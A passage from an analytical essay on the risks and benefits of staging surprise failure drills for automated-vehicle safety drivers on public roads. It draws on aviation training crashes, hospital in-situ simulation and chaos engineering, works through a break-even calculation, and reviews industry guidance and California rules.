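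Choosing a milder fault can make a collision more likely but less severe. In the cruise-control experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, more drivers collided when the system braked weakly than when it didn't brake at all, but they did so at an average of 36 km/h instead of 82 km/h.

The driver may also **overcorrect**. The same simulator had a safety mechanism that stopped the run if the driver lost control by braking or steering too hard, which happened in five of the 48 runs in which the car either sped up by itself or broke the speed limit. In the speed-limit runs, the car was following an accelerating vehicle at a steady two-second gap, so the fault created no immediate danger of a collision, and the two drivers who lost control did so through their own response. Professionals should do better than these ordinary drivers, but a real road has no such safety mechanism.

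A startled driver can press the accelerator instead of the brake. The US road-safety regulator has estimated that such mistakes cause about 16,000 crashes a year in ordinary driving. A safety driver whose foot hovers over the brake is less likely to make this mistake than one whose foot has drifted away during a quiet hour. Nobody has reported a pedal error of this kind in a failure drill.

### Traffic behind and hazards ahead

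A safety driver who responds correctly can still cause a crash, because drivers behind see the car brake hard for no apparent reason. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart. The test car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by 6.75 metres before the second driver brakes, then by another 9 metres every second. The cars collide about three seconds after the test car starts braking, at a closing speed of 32 km/h.

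Rear-end crashes are already common in ordinary testing. Francesca Favarò and colleagues found in 2017 that they made up about 60 percent of 26 crashes that companies reported in California. This is good evidence that people misjudge what test vehicles will do, but it doesn't show that drills make the problem worse. A trigger check can require the road behind the test vehicle to be empty, but a faster vehicle may arrive before the drill ends.

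A real hazard can also appear in front of the car during the drill, because the trigger check covers the road at only one moment. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 12 metres in 2.4 seconds, so someone well clear of the car when the fault begins can be in front of it by the time the car crosses the line. The driver is then busy with the staged fault. If the trainer staged it by deleting cyclists from the car's perception, the ADS can't detect the real cyclist either. No public account describes such a coincidence, but it becomes more likely with every drill a company runs.

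### A fault that stays and a tool that others could use

**The fault may not clear** when the driver acts. In the cruise-control experiment, it ended when the driver pressed the brake or switched the system off. But 14 of the 21 drivers who avoided a collision after the car sped up by itself did so by changing lane, which left the fault active. At the experiment's rate of acceleration, the car would then gain another 3.5 km/h every second. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a public road it is unsafe for a drill to end only when the driver gives the expected response, because surprised drivers often respond differently.

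The fault injector is itself a weakness because it can override the steering and brakes. A bug could trigger it at the wrong time, or an engineer could leave it enabled in a software release for cars that carry no safety driver. It also gives an attacker a ready-made way to send false commands. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and disabled the accelerator while a journalist was driving on a motorway. Miller and Valasek had to find their own route to the controls, whereas a fault injector is built to provide one. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attack through a fault injector remains hypothetical.

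### The crash at Darwin

On 22 March 2010, a training captain and another pilot took off from Darwin, in northern Australia, in an Embraer 120, a 30-seat aircraft with two propellers. Each had flown more than 3,000 hours on the type, and they carried no passengers. The flight was a routine check of the other pilot's skills and included a simulated engine failure just after take-off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control* (2012) uses data from the aircraft's recorders to reconstruct what happened almost second by second.

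When an engine on this aircraft really fails, a system called autofeather turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to cut their drag. Under the airline's procedure, instructors were to imitate this by reducing the engine to a low power setting that gives about the same drag as a feathered propeller. One second after lift-off, the captain said "simulated only" and pulled the left engine's lever back further, to idle. The airflow then drove the propeller, which added a great deal of drag. He had simulated the loss of both the engine and autofeather, but the investigators could not tell whether he meant to.

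The pilot under check held the nose too high, lost speed and let the aircraft bank toward the idling engine. He also added power to the right engine, which made the aircraft harder to keep straight. About 15 seconds into the drill, the heading was close to 20 degrees off, the limit for the exercise. The captain told him to "disengage", probably meaning an automatic stabiliser, and repeated the instruction after the stall warning sounded. The captain never restored power to the left engine. The aircraft rolled onto its back and hit the ground 24 seconds after the drill began, killing both pilots.

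Simulator tests showed that restoring power after the aircraft had passed its limits could have saved it. The captain had perhaps four or five seconds to do this. According to the ATSB, he may have been waiting to see how the other pilot would respond, and both may have hesitated because the pilot being checked risked failing. Any trainer who runs a surprise drill faces the same temptation to wait, because intervening early spoils the test.

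Instructors had made this mistake before. In 1995, at Tamworth in New South Wales, one pulled an engine back to idle four seconds after a night take-off, and two trainees died. In 2000 another did the same at Williamtown, and the pilot could not control the aircraft until power came back. The regulator issued clearer guidance in 2007, and the Darwin airline's manual prohibited the practice by specifying the correct setting, but it still happened. A fault injected into a car can likewise be worse than the one the trainer planned if it also disables something that would have helped.

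Even a correctly simulated engine failure removes some protection against a real one. Reducing power disarms autofeather on that engine, so if the engine then really fails, the crew have to feather the propeller by hand.

On another flight, near Lake George in 2004, a staged fault didn't clear. The instructor shut down an engine at altitude and used the wrong procedure to prepare for restarting it. The crew lost control and recovered about 450 feet above the ground. They didn't understand what had gone wrong and tried to restart the engine with the propeller still in the wrong position. They lost control again and recovered at about 300 feet.

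The Darwin flight was to have been one of the airline's last checks of this kind in a real aircraft. Embraer had strongly recommended simulator training six months earlier, and a suitable simulator had been in Melbourne since May 2009, but getting instructors approved to use it for the airline's regular checks was taking time. The airline moved most of this training to the simulator shortly after the crash. The ATSB thought that making simulators compulsory could eliminate such accidents in aircraft of this size. It accepted practice in the air where no suitable simulator exists, as long as crews follow good procedures and know the hazards.

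### The crash near Renmark

Seven years later, a simulated engine failure killed three people near Renmark, in South Australia. The chief pilot of Rossair, a charter company, was testing the pilot flying, who was rejoining the company. An inspector from the aviation regulator was assessing the chief pilot. They took off on 30 May 2017 in a Cessna 441, a small twin-propeller aircraft, and began the exercise about 400 feet above the ground. The aircraft did not reach its target speed or climb as it should have. Nobody restored normal power in time, and about 40 seconds into the exercise the aircraft went out of control, too low to recover.

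The ATSB's *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving Cessna 441, VH-XMJ* (2020) is less certain about the cause because the aircraft carried no flight recorder. The way the chief pilot simulated the engine failure, the way the other pilot handled it, or both, probably reduced the aircraft's performance. Rossair's written procedure, which the regulator had approved, began by setting the engine to idle, as the captain at Darwin had done. Cessna advised practising engine failures at 5,000 feet.

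The people on board were less able to stop the exercise than their experience suggests. Apart from one practice flight the week before, the pilot flying had not flown a Cessna 441 since August 2014. The inspector knew the type best, but he sat behind the pilots and had no headset connecting him to them. If he saw a problem, the plan was for him to tap the chief pilot on the shoulder. A test car with a second crew member may have the same weakness, since that person can prevent a crash only if they notice the problem and have a quick way to act.

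The ATSB recommends practising this emergency in a simulator if possible. Six years after the crash, it was still clarifying the recommended procedure with operators to prevent a repeat (*Clarification of simulated engine failure exercise procedures for Cessna 441 operators*, 2023).

### Practice accidents and real ones

The Renmark investigators also compared practice emergencies with real ones. Their figures cover small twin-engine aircraft in Australia from 2008 to 2017, so they exclude the heavier aircraft at Darwin.

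| | Practised engine failures | Real engine failures and malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 9 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 3 | 2 |
| Number of events | Unknown | About 450 |

The figure of 450 is an estimate based on the ATSB's statement that the nine accidents were 2 percent of all engine failures and malfunctions. Four of the nine followed the loss of one engine during take-off or climb and injured nobody. The one fatal accident began with an engine problem at about 7,500 feet.

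Practice therefore killed slightly more people than real failures did, but one fatal accident of each kind is far too few to compare. Good training may also be the reason so few real failures ended in deaths. The investigators could not tell whether the benefits of low-level practice outweighed the risks, because nobody records how often pilots do it. Car companies that run drills without publishing how many would leave the same gap in the data.

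### How far the comparison carries to cars

Cars have a large advantage over aircraft in these drills because they can usually stop. An aircraft that has just taken off has to keep flying, whereas a driver on an empty road can end most drills safely by braking to a halt. Stopping is less safe in a motorway lane with traffic behind.

In other ways, a drill is riskier in a car than in an aircraft. The crew at Darwin had about 15 seconds before they reached the limit of the exercise, while a drifting car can leave its lane in 2.4 seconds. An instructor in an aircraft has a full set of controls, but the second person in a test car often has none. Airlines kept simulated engine failures off passenger flights, and everyone who died at Darwin and Renmark was there to carry out or assess the exercise. On a public road, other drivers and passengers have not agreed to take part, and they may be only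 a metre or two away in the next lane.

Safety drivers could also face drills much more often than airline pilots do. Australian rules called for pilots to have such skills checked at least every six months. A safety driver who had one drill a week would face about 50 a year, so each drill would have to be far safer than a pilot's check for the yearly risk to be the same.

### Emergencies staged in hospitals

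Hospitals also stage emergencies among bystanders. In these drills, called in situ simulations, staff treat a mannequin on a working ward, sometimes without warning. The drills take people, a room and equipment away from real patients, and hospitals often cancel them when the ward is busy.

Training materials can also reach patients. In 2014 and 2015 US health authorities found that more than 40 people had received non-sterile intravenous fluid made for training. Many fell ill and one died, although the authorities could not say whether the fluid caused the death. The bags had reached clinics through the supply chain, not through a drill, but Daniel Raemer, a simulation specialist in Boston, warned in 2014 that drills in clinical areas could cause the same kind of mix-up if someone left training drugs or altered equipment behind. The equivalent in vehicle testing would be a car whose software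 still contained a drill's fault after the drill had ended.

In a Danish trial reported in 2015, Jette Led Sørensen and colleagues randomly assigned 100 maternity and operating-theatre staff to simulation training either on the ward or in rooms elsewhere in the hospital. The two groups learned about equally well, though the ward group found the simulation more authentic and suggested more changes to how the hospital worked. Both groups knew they were in a simulation, so the trial doesn't show what surprise would add, but it is evidence against assuming that a more realistic setting must teach more.

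### Harms that outlast the drill

A driver who has experienced several drills may **take a real failure for an exercise** and wait for the backstop. A similar doubt arose on 11 September 2001, when US air-defence staff were taking part in an exercise and a civilian controller telephoned about a hijacked aircraft. The reply was "Is this real-world or exercise?" The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise had not slowed the military response, and may have speeded it up because more staff were on duty. But the staff could settle the question in seconds by asking the caller, which a driver in a swerving car cannot do.

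A safety driver might also make the opposite mistake, taking a mild staged fault for an emergency and swerving needlessly. A similar mistake happened in Hawaii in January 2018, when a supervisor ran an unannounced missile drill with a recorded message that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". One officer, who said he believed the message, sent a warning to phones across the state, which took 38 minutes to correct.

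Drills could also cause **premature takeovers** by making safety drivers more ready to respond. Artificial signals had that effect on readiness in laboratory watch-keeping, but nobody has measured it in safety drivers. Each unneeded takeover can surprise drivers behind and spoil the test data.

A drill is meant to make drivers somewhat distrustful of the ADS, but it may also make them distrust their employer. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz tested its staff and students with a fake email about an Ebola case on campus. It later apologised, acknowledging that the email had caused panic and might have undermined trust in real health messages. Safety drivers who feel tricked might likewise doubt a genuine warning from their company, or stop reporting their own lapses. This is a guess about drivers, but if it is right, the harm could be serious for a company that depends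 on their honest reports.

**The stress of being tested** is better documented. In its Renmark investigation, the ATSB cites a New Zealand accident inquiry on "evaluative stress", the strain of having someone judge your flying, and an Australian inquiry on the risk of sleeping badly before a check flight. The ATSB found too little evidence to say that stress affected the chief pilot at Renmark. In a study of unannounced drills in a maternity unit by Sørensen's group, most staff supported the drills, but some, particularly midwives, found them stressful. Unlike a pilot who knows the date of a check flight, a driver who might face a covert drill on any shift could feel under examination on every shift. The Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed already feared punishment for accidents.

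Lastly, drills can **distort test records**. California originally required companies to report disengagements (when a test car leaves autonomous mode) if the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. A staged fault can look like either. In a similar case, Bosch's first report listed hundreds of disengagements in fewer than 1,000 miles and described them as planned tests. Anyone who calculated miles per disengagement without reading the descriptions would have thought Bosch's cars failed often.

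Small labelling errors matter too. In the earlier example of a fleet with four real failures and eight drills a day, mislabelling one drill in 20 as real would inflate the failure count by 10 percent, which could hide an improvement between two software versions. The reverse error is more dangerous. If the ADS really fails during a drill, the failure may be logged as an effect of the injected fault, and the engineers will have no reason to look for the defect.

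## When a drill prevents more harm than it causes

Despite these hazards, drills could still reduce harm overall, because a driver who stays alert and in practice should catch real failures that would otherwise hurt people. A short calculation can compare the harm drills cause with the harm they prevent. Most of its inputs are unknown, but it shows which ones matter and how safe a drill has to be.

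### The break-even condition

Suppose real failures that need a takeover occur at a rate of *f* per hour, and drills at a rate of *d* per hour. The driver misses a share *m*₀ of real failures without drills and a smaller share *m*₁ with drills. When the driver misses a drill, the backstop fails with probability *b*, and the resulting harm averages *s* times the harm from a missed real failure.

Drills then prevent *f*(*m*₀ − *m*₁) missed failures per hour. They also add *d*·*m*₁ missed drills per hour, and a share *b* of those get past the backstop. If drills that the driver handles do no harm, the programme reduces harm overall only if

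*f*(*m*₀ − *m*₁) > *d*·*m*₁·*b*·*s*

The unit of harm on both sides of the condition is one average missed failure, so a company can use the condition without assigning a value to an injury or a death. The condition assumes that drivers are as likely to miss a drill as a real failure, which won't be true if they learn to recognise drills.

Suppose, using invented values, that real failures occur once per 500 hours, drills occur once per 20 hours, and the drills cut drivers' miss rate from 10 to 5 percent. The drills then prevent 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 missed real failures per hour and add 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 missed drills per hour. That is 25 missed drills for every missed real failure prevented, so the drills prevent more harm than they cause only if *b*·*s* is below 1/25, or 0.04. If the backstop fails in 2 percent of missed drills, and each time it fails the harm is half that of a missed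 real failure, *b*·*s* is 0.01, which is below the limit.

That comparison is too favorable to road drills because it assumes the company would otherwise do nothing. Suppose that closed-course drills alone would bring the miss rate down to 6 percent. Road drills would then account for only the last percentage point of the reduction, or 0.00002 fewer missed failures per hour. Drivers would miss 125 drills for each additional real failure they caught because of road drills, so the limit on *b*·*s* would fall to 0.008 and the same drill would cause more harm than it prevents.

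Drills that the driver handles can cause harm too, for example if the driver brakes and someone runs into the back of the car. If *h* is the average harm from a handled drill, in the same units, the condition becomes

*f*(*m*₀ − *m*₁) > *d*·*m*₁·*b*·*s* + *d*(1 − *m*₁)·*h*

In the example, handled drills outnumber missed ones by 19 to 1, so even small harms from handled drills add up. If *b*·*s* is 0.01, missed drills cancel a quarter of the benefit compared with doing nothing. For the rest of the benefit to cover the harm from handled drills, *h* can be at most about 0.0016.

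Suppose that one missed real failure in ten ends in a crash and the others end harmlessly. A crash then does as much harm as ten average missed failures, so the limit allows one equally serious crash in about 6,300 handled drills. A fleet of 40 cars that each drive ten hours a day would run 20 drills a day and reach 6,300 drills in 11 months. A full account would also include crashes caused by extra unneeded takeovers between drills.

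### What changes as failures become rarer

Ignoring handled drills again, the condition can be rearranged to give the limit on *b*·*s* directly:

*b*·*s* < (*f*/*d*) × (*m*₀/*m*₁ − 1)

The first factor is the number of real failures per drill. The second depends on the proportion by which drills reduce the miss rate. If drills always halve it, the second factor is 1 and the limit equals the number of real failures per drill, however inattentive the drivers were initially.

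The table keeps drills at one per 20 hours and lets drivers miss more as failures become rarer. The miss rates are again invented.

| Real failures | Missed without drills | Limit on *b*·*s* if drills halve the miss rate | Limit on *b*·*s* if drills cut it to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 500 hours | 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 25% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 per 5,000 hours | 40% | 0.004 | 0.028 |
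| 1 per 50,000 hours | 80% | 0.0004 | 0.006 |

In the last column, the case for drills gets stronger only in the second row, where the driver's miss rate rises faster than the failure rate falls, as in the valley of degraded supervision that Koopman and Osyk describe. The limit falls again below that row. The last column also assumes that one drill per 20 hours would hold the miss rate at 5 percent no matter how rare real failures became, which nobody has shown.

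A company could run fewer drills as failures become rarer. That would keep the first factor from shrinking, but one drill every 200 hours may no longer keep drivers alert.

Drills are worth running only if the driver might miss a real failure, but that driver might also miss the drill. The problem is worst at the start, when the programme has not yet made drivers less likely to miss a drill or prevented any harm. A drill therefore has to be safe even when the driver does nothing.

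### Making a missed drill harmless

**Limits on the size and duration of the fault** lower *s* and make the fault easier for the backstop to correct. In the earlier example of a car drifting toward the shoulder, the driver began to steer back after two seconds. A backstop that steers back after 1.5 seconds, as firmly as that driver did, stops the drift 44 centimetres short of the lane line but ends the drill before the driver has responded. A backstop that waits 2.1 seconds gives the driver time to respond but leaves only 6 centimetres. If it waits another 0.2 seconds, the car crosses the line.

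A gentler fault gives the driver more time to act, but it also takes longer to notice. Halving the sideways acceleration gives the car one more second before it reaches the line. A driver who notices the drift once the car has moved 15 centimetres will notice it 0.4 seconds later, and so gains only 0.6 seconds in which to act.

**Automatic cancellation** lowers *h* because the driver doesn't have to work against the injected command, and lowers *b* because it removes the fault before the backstop has to correct the car. It should trigger when the driver takes any firm action or presses a cancel button, or when the car strays past a set limit. The difficulty is choosing that limit.

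Software companies face a similar problem in chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing faults in live services to check that the service as a whole keeps working. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at Netflix that automatically stops an experiment if too many customers seem to be affected. The engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially because a single television that kept failing could trigger it. Similarly, a tight limit on lane position might cancel drills whenever a crosswind moved the car, but a looser limit would respond later to real danger.

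**An independent backstop** lowers *b* directly. It could be a separate controller that keeps the car in its lane, or a trained person with a second brake pedal. An automatic backstop needs its own sensors, computer and power supply, and the fault injector must not be able to alter its commands. It also cannot rely on the ADS's perception, which the drill may have corrupted.

Testing a safeguard can cause a disaster. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a book chapter on chaos engineering, describes how the 1986 Chernobyl accident began with an attempt to verify a backup power source for the coolant pumps. A drill that switches off part of a car's protection to test the driver carries the same risk.

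A company can measure *b* on a closed course by telling drivers to do nothing and counting how often the backstop fails. If it never fails in 375 trials, the company can be about 95 percent confident that *b* is below 0.008. Showing that *b* is below the limit in the bottom row of the table would take 7,500 trials without a failure if *s* were 1. A change to the backstop or the software around it could make many of those trials out of date.

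These trials may also underestimate *b*, the chance that the backstop fails *when the driver has missed the fault*, because the same conditions can impair both. Low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera as well as the driver. A company won't discover such shared failures if it runs all its trials on clear mornings with drivers who are only pretending to be inattentive.

Under BSI's *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), a safety case for a British trial should show, among other things, that the crew can always override the system being tested and return it to a stable, safe state. A company that adds a fault injector would need to show that the crew can still do this while a fault is active.

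### Deciding when not to run a drill

Hospitals that simulate emergencies on working wards agree beforehand on conditions that rule out a simulation. *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety* (2018) defines these as conditions under which staff should cancel, postpone, move or reschedule it.

Croft, Gerhart and colleagues (2026), in *National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor*, list the rules for cancelling simulations at a hospital in St. Louis. Staff must cancel a simulation during a severe weather alert, an inspection or a mass-casualty drill, after a serious injury to a first responder, or when the department's status is "red" or "black". That status depends on patient numbers, waiting times and staffing. Staff shortages weigh against running a simulation but don't rule it out. The hospital cancelled six of its first 16 planned sessions.

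Fixed rules protect against a trainer's eagerness to run a drill. A trainer who has waited all week for an empty road may be tempted to overlook a distant cyclist. *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation*, a review, describes such rules as particularly robust because they do not rely on one person's judgement at the time.

Rules that work also stop many drills. *Enhancing Safety of a System-Wide In Situ Simulation Program Using No-Go Considerations* (Minors, Yusaf and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in which staff at 11 New York hospitals checked 13 no-go considerations before each session. They completed 223 of the 274 sessions they had scheduled. Nobody recorded why 22 percent of the remaining sessions did not go ahead, so the programme learned less than it could have. *Design of simulation-based medical education* gives cancellation rates of 28 to 67 percent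 for unannounced simulations. If a car company's rules almost never cancel a drill, they may be too loose.

There is little evidence that these rules keep patients safe. *Building an Adaptable Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Simulation Portfolio* describes a children's intensive-care unit that ran simulations under agreed criteria, where no logged safety report listed a simulation as a cause. That is reassuring, but staff might not connect a patient's delayed treatment with a drill nearby.

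Hospitals can also abandon a simulation partway through. *Inhospital cardiac arrest* reports that 36 simulations were run, six of which were interrupted, and another 30 were cancelled, 12 of them because of acutely ill patients. *Uncovering success stories* reports that staff in Canadian emergency departments thought it important to be able to leave a simulation when needed. A car drill is over in seconds, so the check beforehand has to catch nearly every reason not to run it.

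**Clear surroundings** lower both *s* and *h*, but the clear area has to cover the whole drill. During a four-second drill at 20 metres per second, the test car travels 80 metres and then needs about 25 more to stop. A vehicle approaching from behind at 30 metres per second gains 40 metres on the test car in those four seconds, before the test car brakes. The road must also be wide enough for the driver's correction, as BSI advises for any trial route. Sensors can't confirm that an area is clear if a hedge or a bend hides part of it.

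Low speed helps because halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter and, at the same steering angle, doubles the time before the car reaches the lane line, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. But slow roads tend to have pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars, while motorways have few of these but much faster traffic. A slow, wide and reliably empty road would avoid both problems, but it would be close to a closed course.

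A car company's list of reasons to cancel a drill should therefore also cover the car and the people inside it. These could include passengers on board, a driver near the end of a stint, an unexplained real fault earlier in the day, or a software release the driver has not used before.

### Preparing the people in the car

Drivers who become proficient off the road have a lower miss rate and are less likely to respond clumsily. *Adaptive functional testing for autonomous trucks* (Elgharbawy, Scherhaufer and colleagues, 2019) describes how software at the German manufacturer Daimler is tested first in the laboratory, then in driving simulators, and then on test tracks and public roads. The same order makes sense for drivers. But a good record on the track is weaker evidence than it looks, because a driver who handles all 20 of 20 track drills could still plausibly miss one in seven over the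 long run.

**An informed second crew member** lowers *b* by acting as a further backstop. This person must know which fault is coming and when, and have a brake pedal or cancel button within reach. Brazil and Purdy's (2018) hospital checklist, *In situ simulation safety checklist*, includes naming a safety lead, telling the staff nearby that a simulation is under way, and explicitly encouraging staff, patients and families to speak up. In a car, the second crew member could be the safety lead, with clear authority to stop the drill.

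The arrangement can fail if the second person gives the drill away by tensing up or staring at the steering wheel. The driver may also wait for help after getting used to having a colleague with a brake pedal.

Telling the driver immediately that the mistake was a drill keeps them from concluding that the car corrected itself, which helps keep the miss rate down afterwards. Bentley, Meshel and colleagues (2022), in *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation*, combined disclosure with surprise in 74 simulations at a New York hospital. Staff learned from monthly emails that unannounced simulations would take place, but not when. Most simulations lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and the teams discussed each one immediately afterwards for 10 to 30 minutes.

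A safety driver should be told that a failure was a drill as soon as the car is stable, and should then stop somewhere safe to discuss it. With one drill every 20 hours, a 15-minute discussion takes just over 1 percent of driving time. The drawback of disclosure is that the driver then knows another drill is unlikely for a while.

### Limits on the whole programme

In chaos engineering, a fault's blast radius is the part of a service it can affect. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* makes engineers responsible for containing the damage. A typical Netflix experiment affects 1 percent of users, and experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are around to respond. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect no more than 5 percent of traffic in any region, and none may start while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region in trouble.

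Even careful limits can fail. In O'Reilly's chapter, the engineers admit that some of their experiments set off a chain of failures, reached more users than intended and needed an emergency stop. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how companies use the method, found a general preference for experimenting on live services if engineers can control the fault, though some of the writers it covers prefer to use isolated copies.

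Netflix can learn its limits from small mistakes, because a customer whose film won't start can try again. It also sees results quickly. In each experiment, it compares users who get a deliberate fault with an equally large control group who don't. A company with 40 cars would need months to compare drivers with and without drills, and someone could be hurt before it had an answer.

**Stopping rules** limit the damage if the company's estimates turn out to be wrong. In the example, the fleet has about one missed drill a day, so a backstop that fails 2 percent of the time would fail about once every 50 days. Most of those failures would probably cause no crash, so waiting for a crash before suspending drills would be far too late. It would be better to suspend all drills whenever a backstop fails, a car comes within a set distance of the lane line, or a vehicle behind has to brake hard. Netflix's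 software similarly does not repeat an automated experiment that has exposed a problem until someone has looked at it.

The company should also end the programme if drivers who get drills still miss as many surprise faults on a closed course as drivers who don't, since the drills would then be adding risk without improving how well drivers catch faults. It should set that test before the first drill, because managers who have invested in a programme will find reasons to continue it.

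### Safer drills may teach less

Most of these conditions make a drill less like a real failure. The fault is milder, the road is emptier, the car is slower and a colleague is ready to help. Each change lowers the risk but may also reduce what the driver learns.

Suppose a realistic drill has *b*·*s* of 0.02 and cuts the miss rate from 10 to 5 percent. Leaving aside harm from handled drills, it prevents 0.0001 missed failures per hour and causes harm equal to 0.00005, for a net gain of 0.00005. The company then makes the drill ten times safer, but the milder version cuts the miss rate only to 8 percent. The harm falls to 0.000008, and the net gain falls to 0.000032. On these figures, the safer drill is worse overall, although it exposes other road users to far less risk.

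Closed-course drills that reach 6 percent would do better than both versions, because they would prevent 0.00008 missed failures per hour and add no risk to the public. Road drills are therefore worth considering only if they train drivers much better than closed-course drills do, and the conditions that make road drills acceptable tend to remove that advantage.

### Other ways to lower the miss rate

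In closed-course drills, a company can use more severe faults and repeat them many times, because only people who agreed to take part are at risk. The 6 percent in the example is an assumption. If the effect of a track session wears off on the road, more frequent sessions would be the first thing to try, since they take only time and money.

**Apparent drills** almost eliminate the harm from a missed drill, although *h* remains because the driver may brake or swerve in response. More importantly, they may not reduce misses at all. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays. The participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. False alerts therefore give drivers practice with the kind of error that people already detect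 more easily. The experiment used displays rather than a car, but the experiment DEKRA described supports the same conclusion.

Shorter shifts have more direct support. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes Google employees who supervised an early self-driving system on freeways in 2012 and 2013 after two hours of training. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11 percent of sessions under 15 minutes. Some employees fell asleep even though they knew a camera was recording them.

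Part of that difference arises because a longer session leaves more time to do something careless. If the short sessions lasted ten minutes and the long ones an hour, a constant rate of carelessness would lead to a careless act in about 50 percent of the long ones. The remaining gap suggests that people did get worse over time, but the true session lengths could change that conclusion. These employees also had far less training than a professional safety driver.

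*Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier studies suggesting that people with nothing else to do may show signs of fatigue after 15 minutes of automated driving. No company could run 15-minute shifts with one driver, but two trained drivers could swap places every half-hour. Waymo adjusts schedules to the driver's state, checks vigilance during the drive, and gives drivers extra ways to stay engaged.

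**Two-person crews** may miss more failures than they would if each person monitored independently, because people may rely on each other. If each person independently missed 10 percent of failures, both would miss only 1 percent. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss a surprising failure. Telling them that someone would track their individual performance reduced the problem.

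This effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit. Each person would have to miss about 32 percent of failures for the pair to do no better than one person who misses 10 percent. The calculation assumes that their lapses are unrelated, but a long quiet road can make both people inattentive at once. It also assumes that the second person can act in time, but having to shout a warning first would use up part of the two seconds available.

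Even so, a crew that missed 4 percent of failures would prevent 0.00012 missed failures per hour in the example, slightly more than the road drills, without injecting a fault, though the operator would have to pay another salary, which is the main cost.

Driver monitoring is always on, unlike a drill, and it works at busy junctions where a drill would be too dangerous. If a driver has a 10 percent miss rate and half of the misses come from looking away, a camera alert that prevents 80 percent of those lowers the rate to 6 percent. The camera does little to prevent misses that happen while the driver is looking at the road.

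Cameras can also make a drill safer by blocking it whenever the driver looks away. But this removes the drills that would have tested an inattentive driver, leaving those the driver was most likely to handle anyway. For a driver who is looking at a phone, an immediate alert is safer and more useful than a steering fault.

A company can combine these measures, which leaves fewer missed failures for road drills to prevent. If the measures cut the miss rate to 2 percent and road drills then halved it, the drills would prevent another 0.00002 missed failures per hour. Drivers would miss few drills, so the limit on *b*·*s* would return to 0.04. But the fleet would still run just as many drills, and drivers would handle nearly 2,500 of them for every missed failure prevented. Even with a perfect backstop, ordinary braking and steering by alert drivers could then cause more harm than the drills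 prevent.

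## Rules, company practice and the consent of other road users

A drill that prevents more harm than it causes may still break a rule or be unfair to the people it endangers. The clearest published position on road drills is one sentence of voluntary industry guidance. Governments mostly regulate the safety driver and the vehicle without mentioning drills.

### One sentence in the industry's guidance

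The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wrote in 2019 that fault-injection evaluations "should never be conducted on public roads". The sentence ends a paragraph about trainees' first supervised shifts in traffic, when experienced staff check their skills, so it probably means that an examiner must not deliberately introduce a fault to see how the trainee copes.

Because the wording rules out "evaluations", a company might argue that it doesn't cover an unscored practice drill, which is training. That reading would be strained, since the Consortium places fault-injection training on closed courses or in simulators. The drills in the Woven Planet and TuSimple patent filings also time the driver's reactions, so they are evaluations in any ordinary sense.

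The Consortium does let companies test qualified drivers in traffic in other ways. In periodic re-evaluations, drivers can demonstrate basic and defensive driving skills on a public road with an experienced trainer, depending on how complex the evaluation is. A trainer can therefore assess how a driver merges onto a motorway, but cannot stage a steering fault there to see how the driver handles it.

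The Consortium gives no reason where it states the ban, but its advice on driver-monitoring cameras suggests one. It says the cameras should be mature technology that the company has already tested, and that a road test of the ADS should not double as a test of the cameras. The safety driver is the other safeguard in the car, so the same reasoning would rule out testing the driver during a road test. This is an inference, but it fits the rest of the document.

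The Consortium also warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, which is the problem drills are meant to solve. Its remedies include a 15-minute break every two hours and real-time warnings when a driver's attention drifts. It also recommends random, frequent exercises on the closed course, which are close to surprise drills but take place away from the public. These exercises test drivers' responses and teach them to notice when their minds have wandered.

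The Consortium also recommends that managers brief the crew on software changes and known limitations before a trip. An unannounced road drill conflicts with this recommendation because the planned fault is a known limitation that the company hides from the safety driver, the person who most needs to know about it.

The catalogue entry for the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium document dates it to 8 November 2019 and lists no later revision, though one could exist. In December 2020 SAE added content from the document to its road-testing guidance, J3018, which is also voluntary, and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. It is unclear from SAE's public summary whether the added content included the ban.

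### California, Texas and Great Britain

California requires a permit for testing. Its regulations don't mention failure drills, but they require a test driver who is either driving or actively monitoring the car and able to take over immediately. The driver's training must include defensive driving, with practical experience of recovering from hazardous situations. A drill could provide that experience, and the regulations don't specify where drivers should get it.

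Two other conditions make a road drill hard to defend in California. A company must have tested its vehicles under controlled conditions and reasonably concluded that they are safe for the roads where it will test them. For a drill, it would need to show that the vehicles are still safe while a fault is active. The driver must also obey traffic law while the vehicle is in autonomous mode. A drift breaks no lane rule if the driver corrects it inside the lane, but it could if the driver misses it. Both conditions come from the regulations as they stood before an overhaul that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025.

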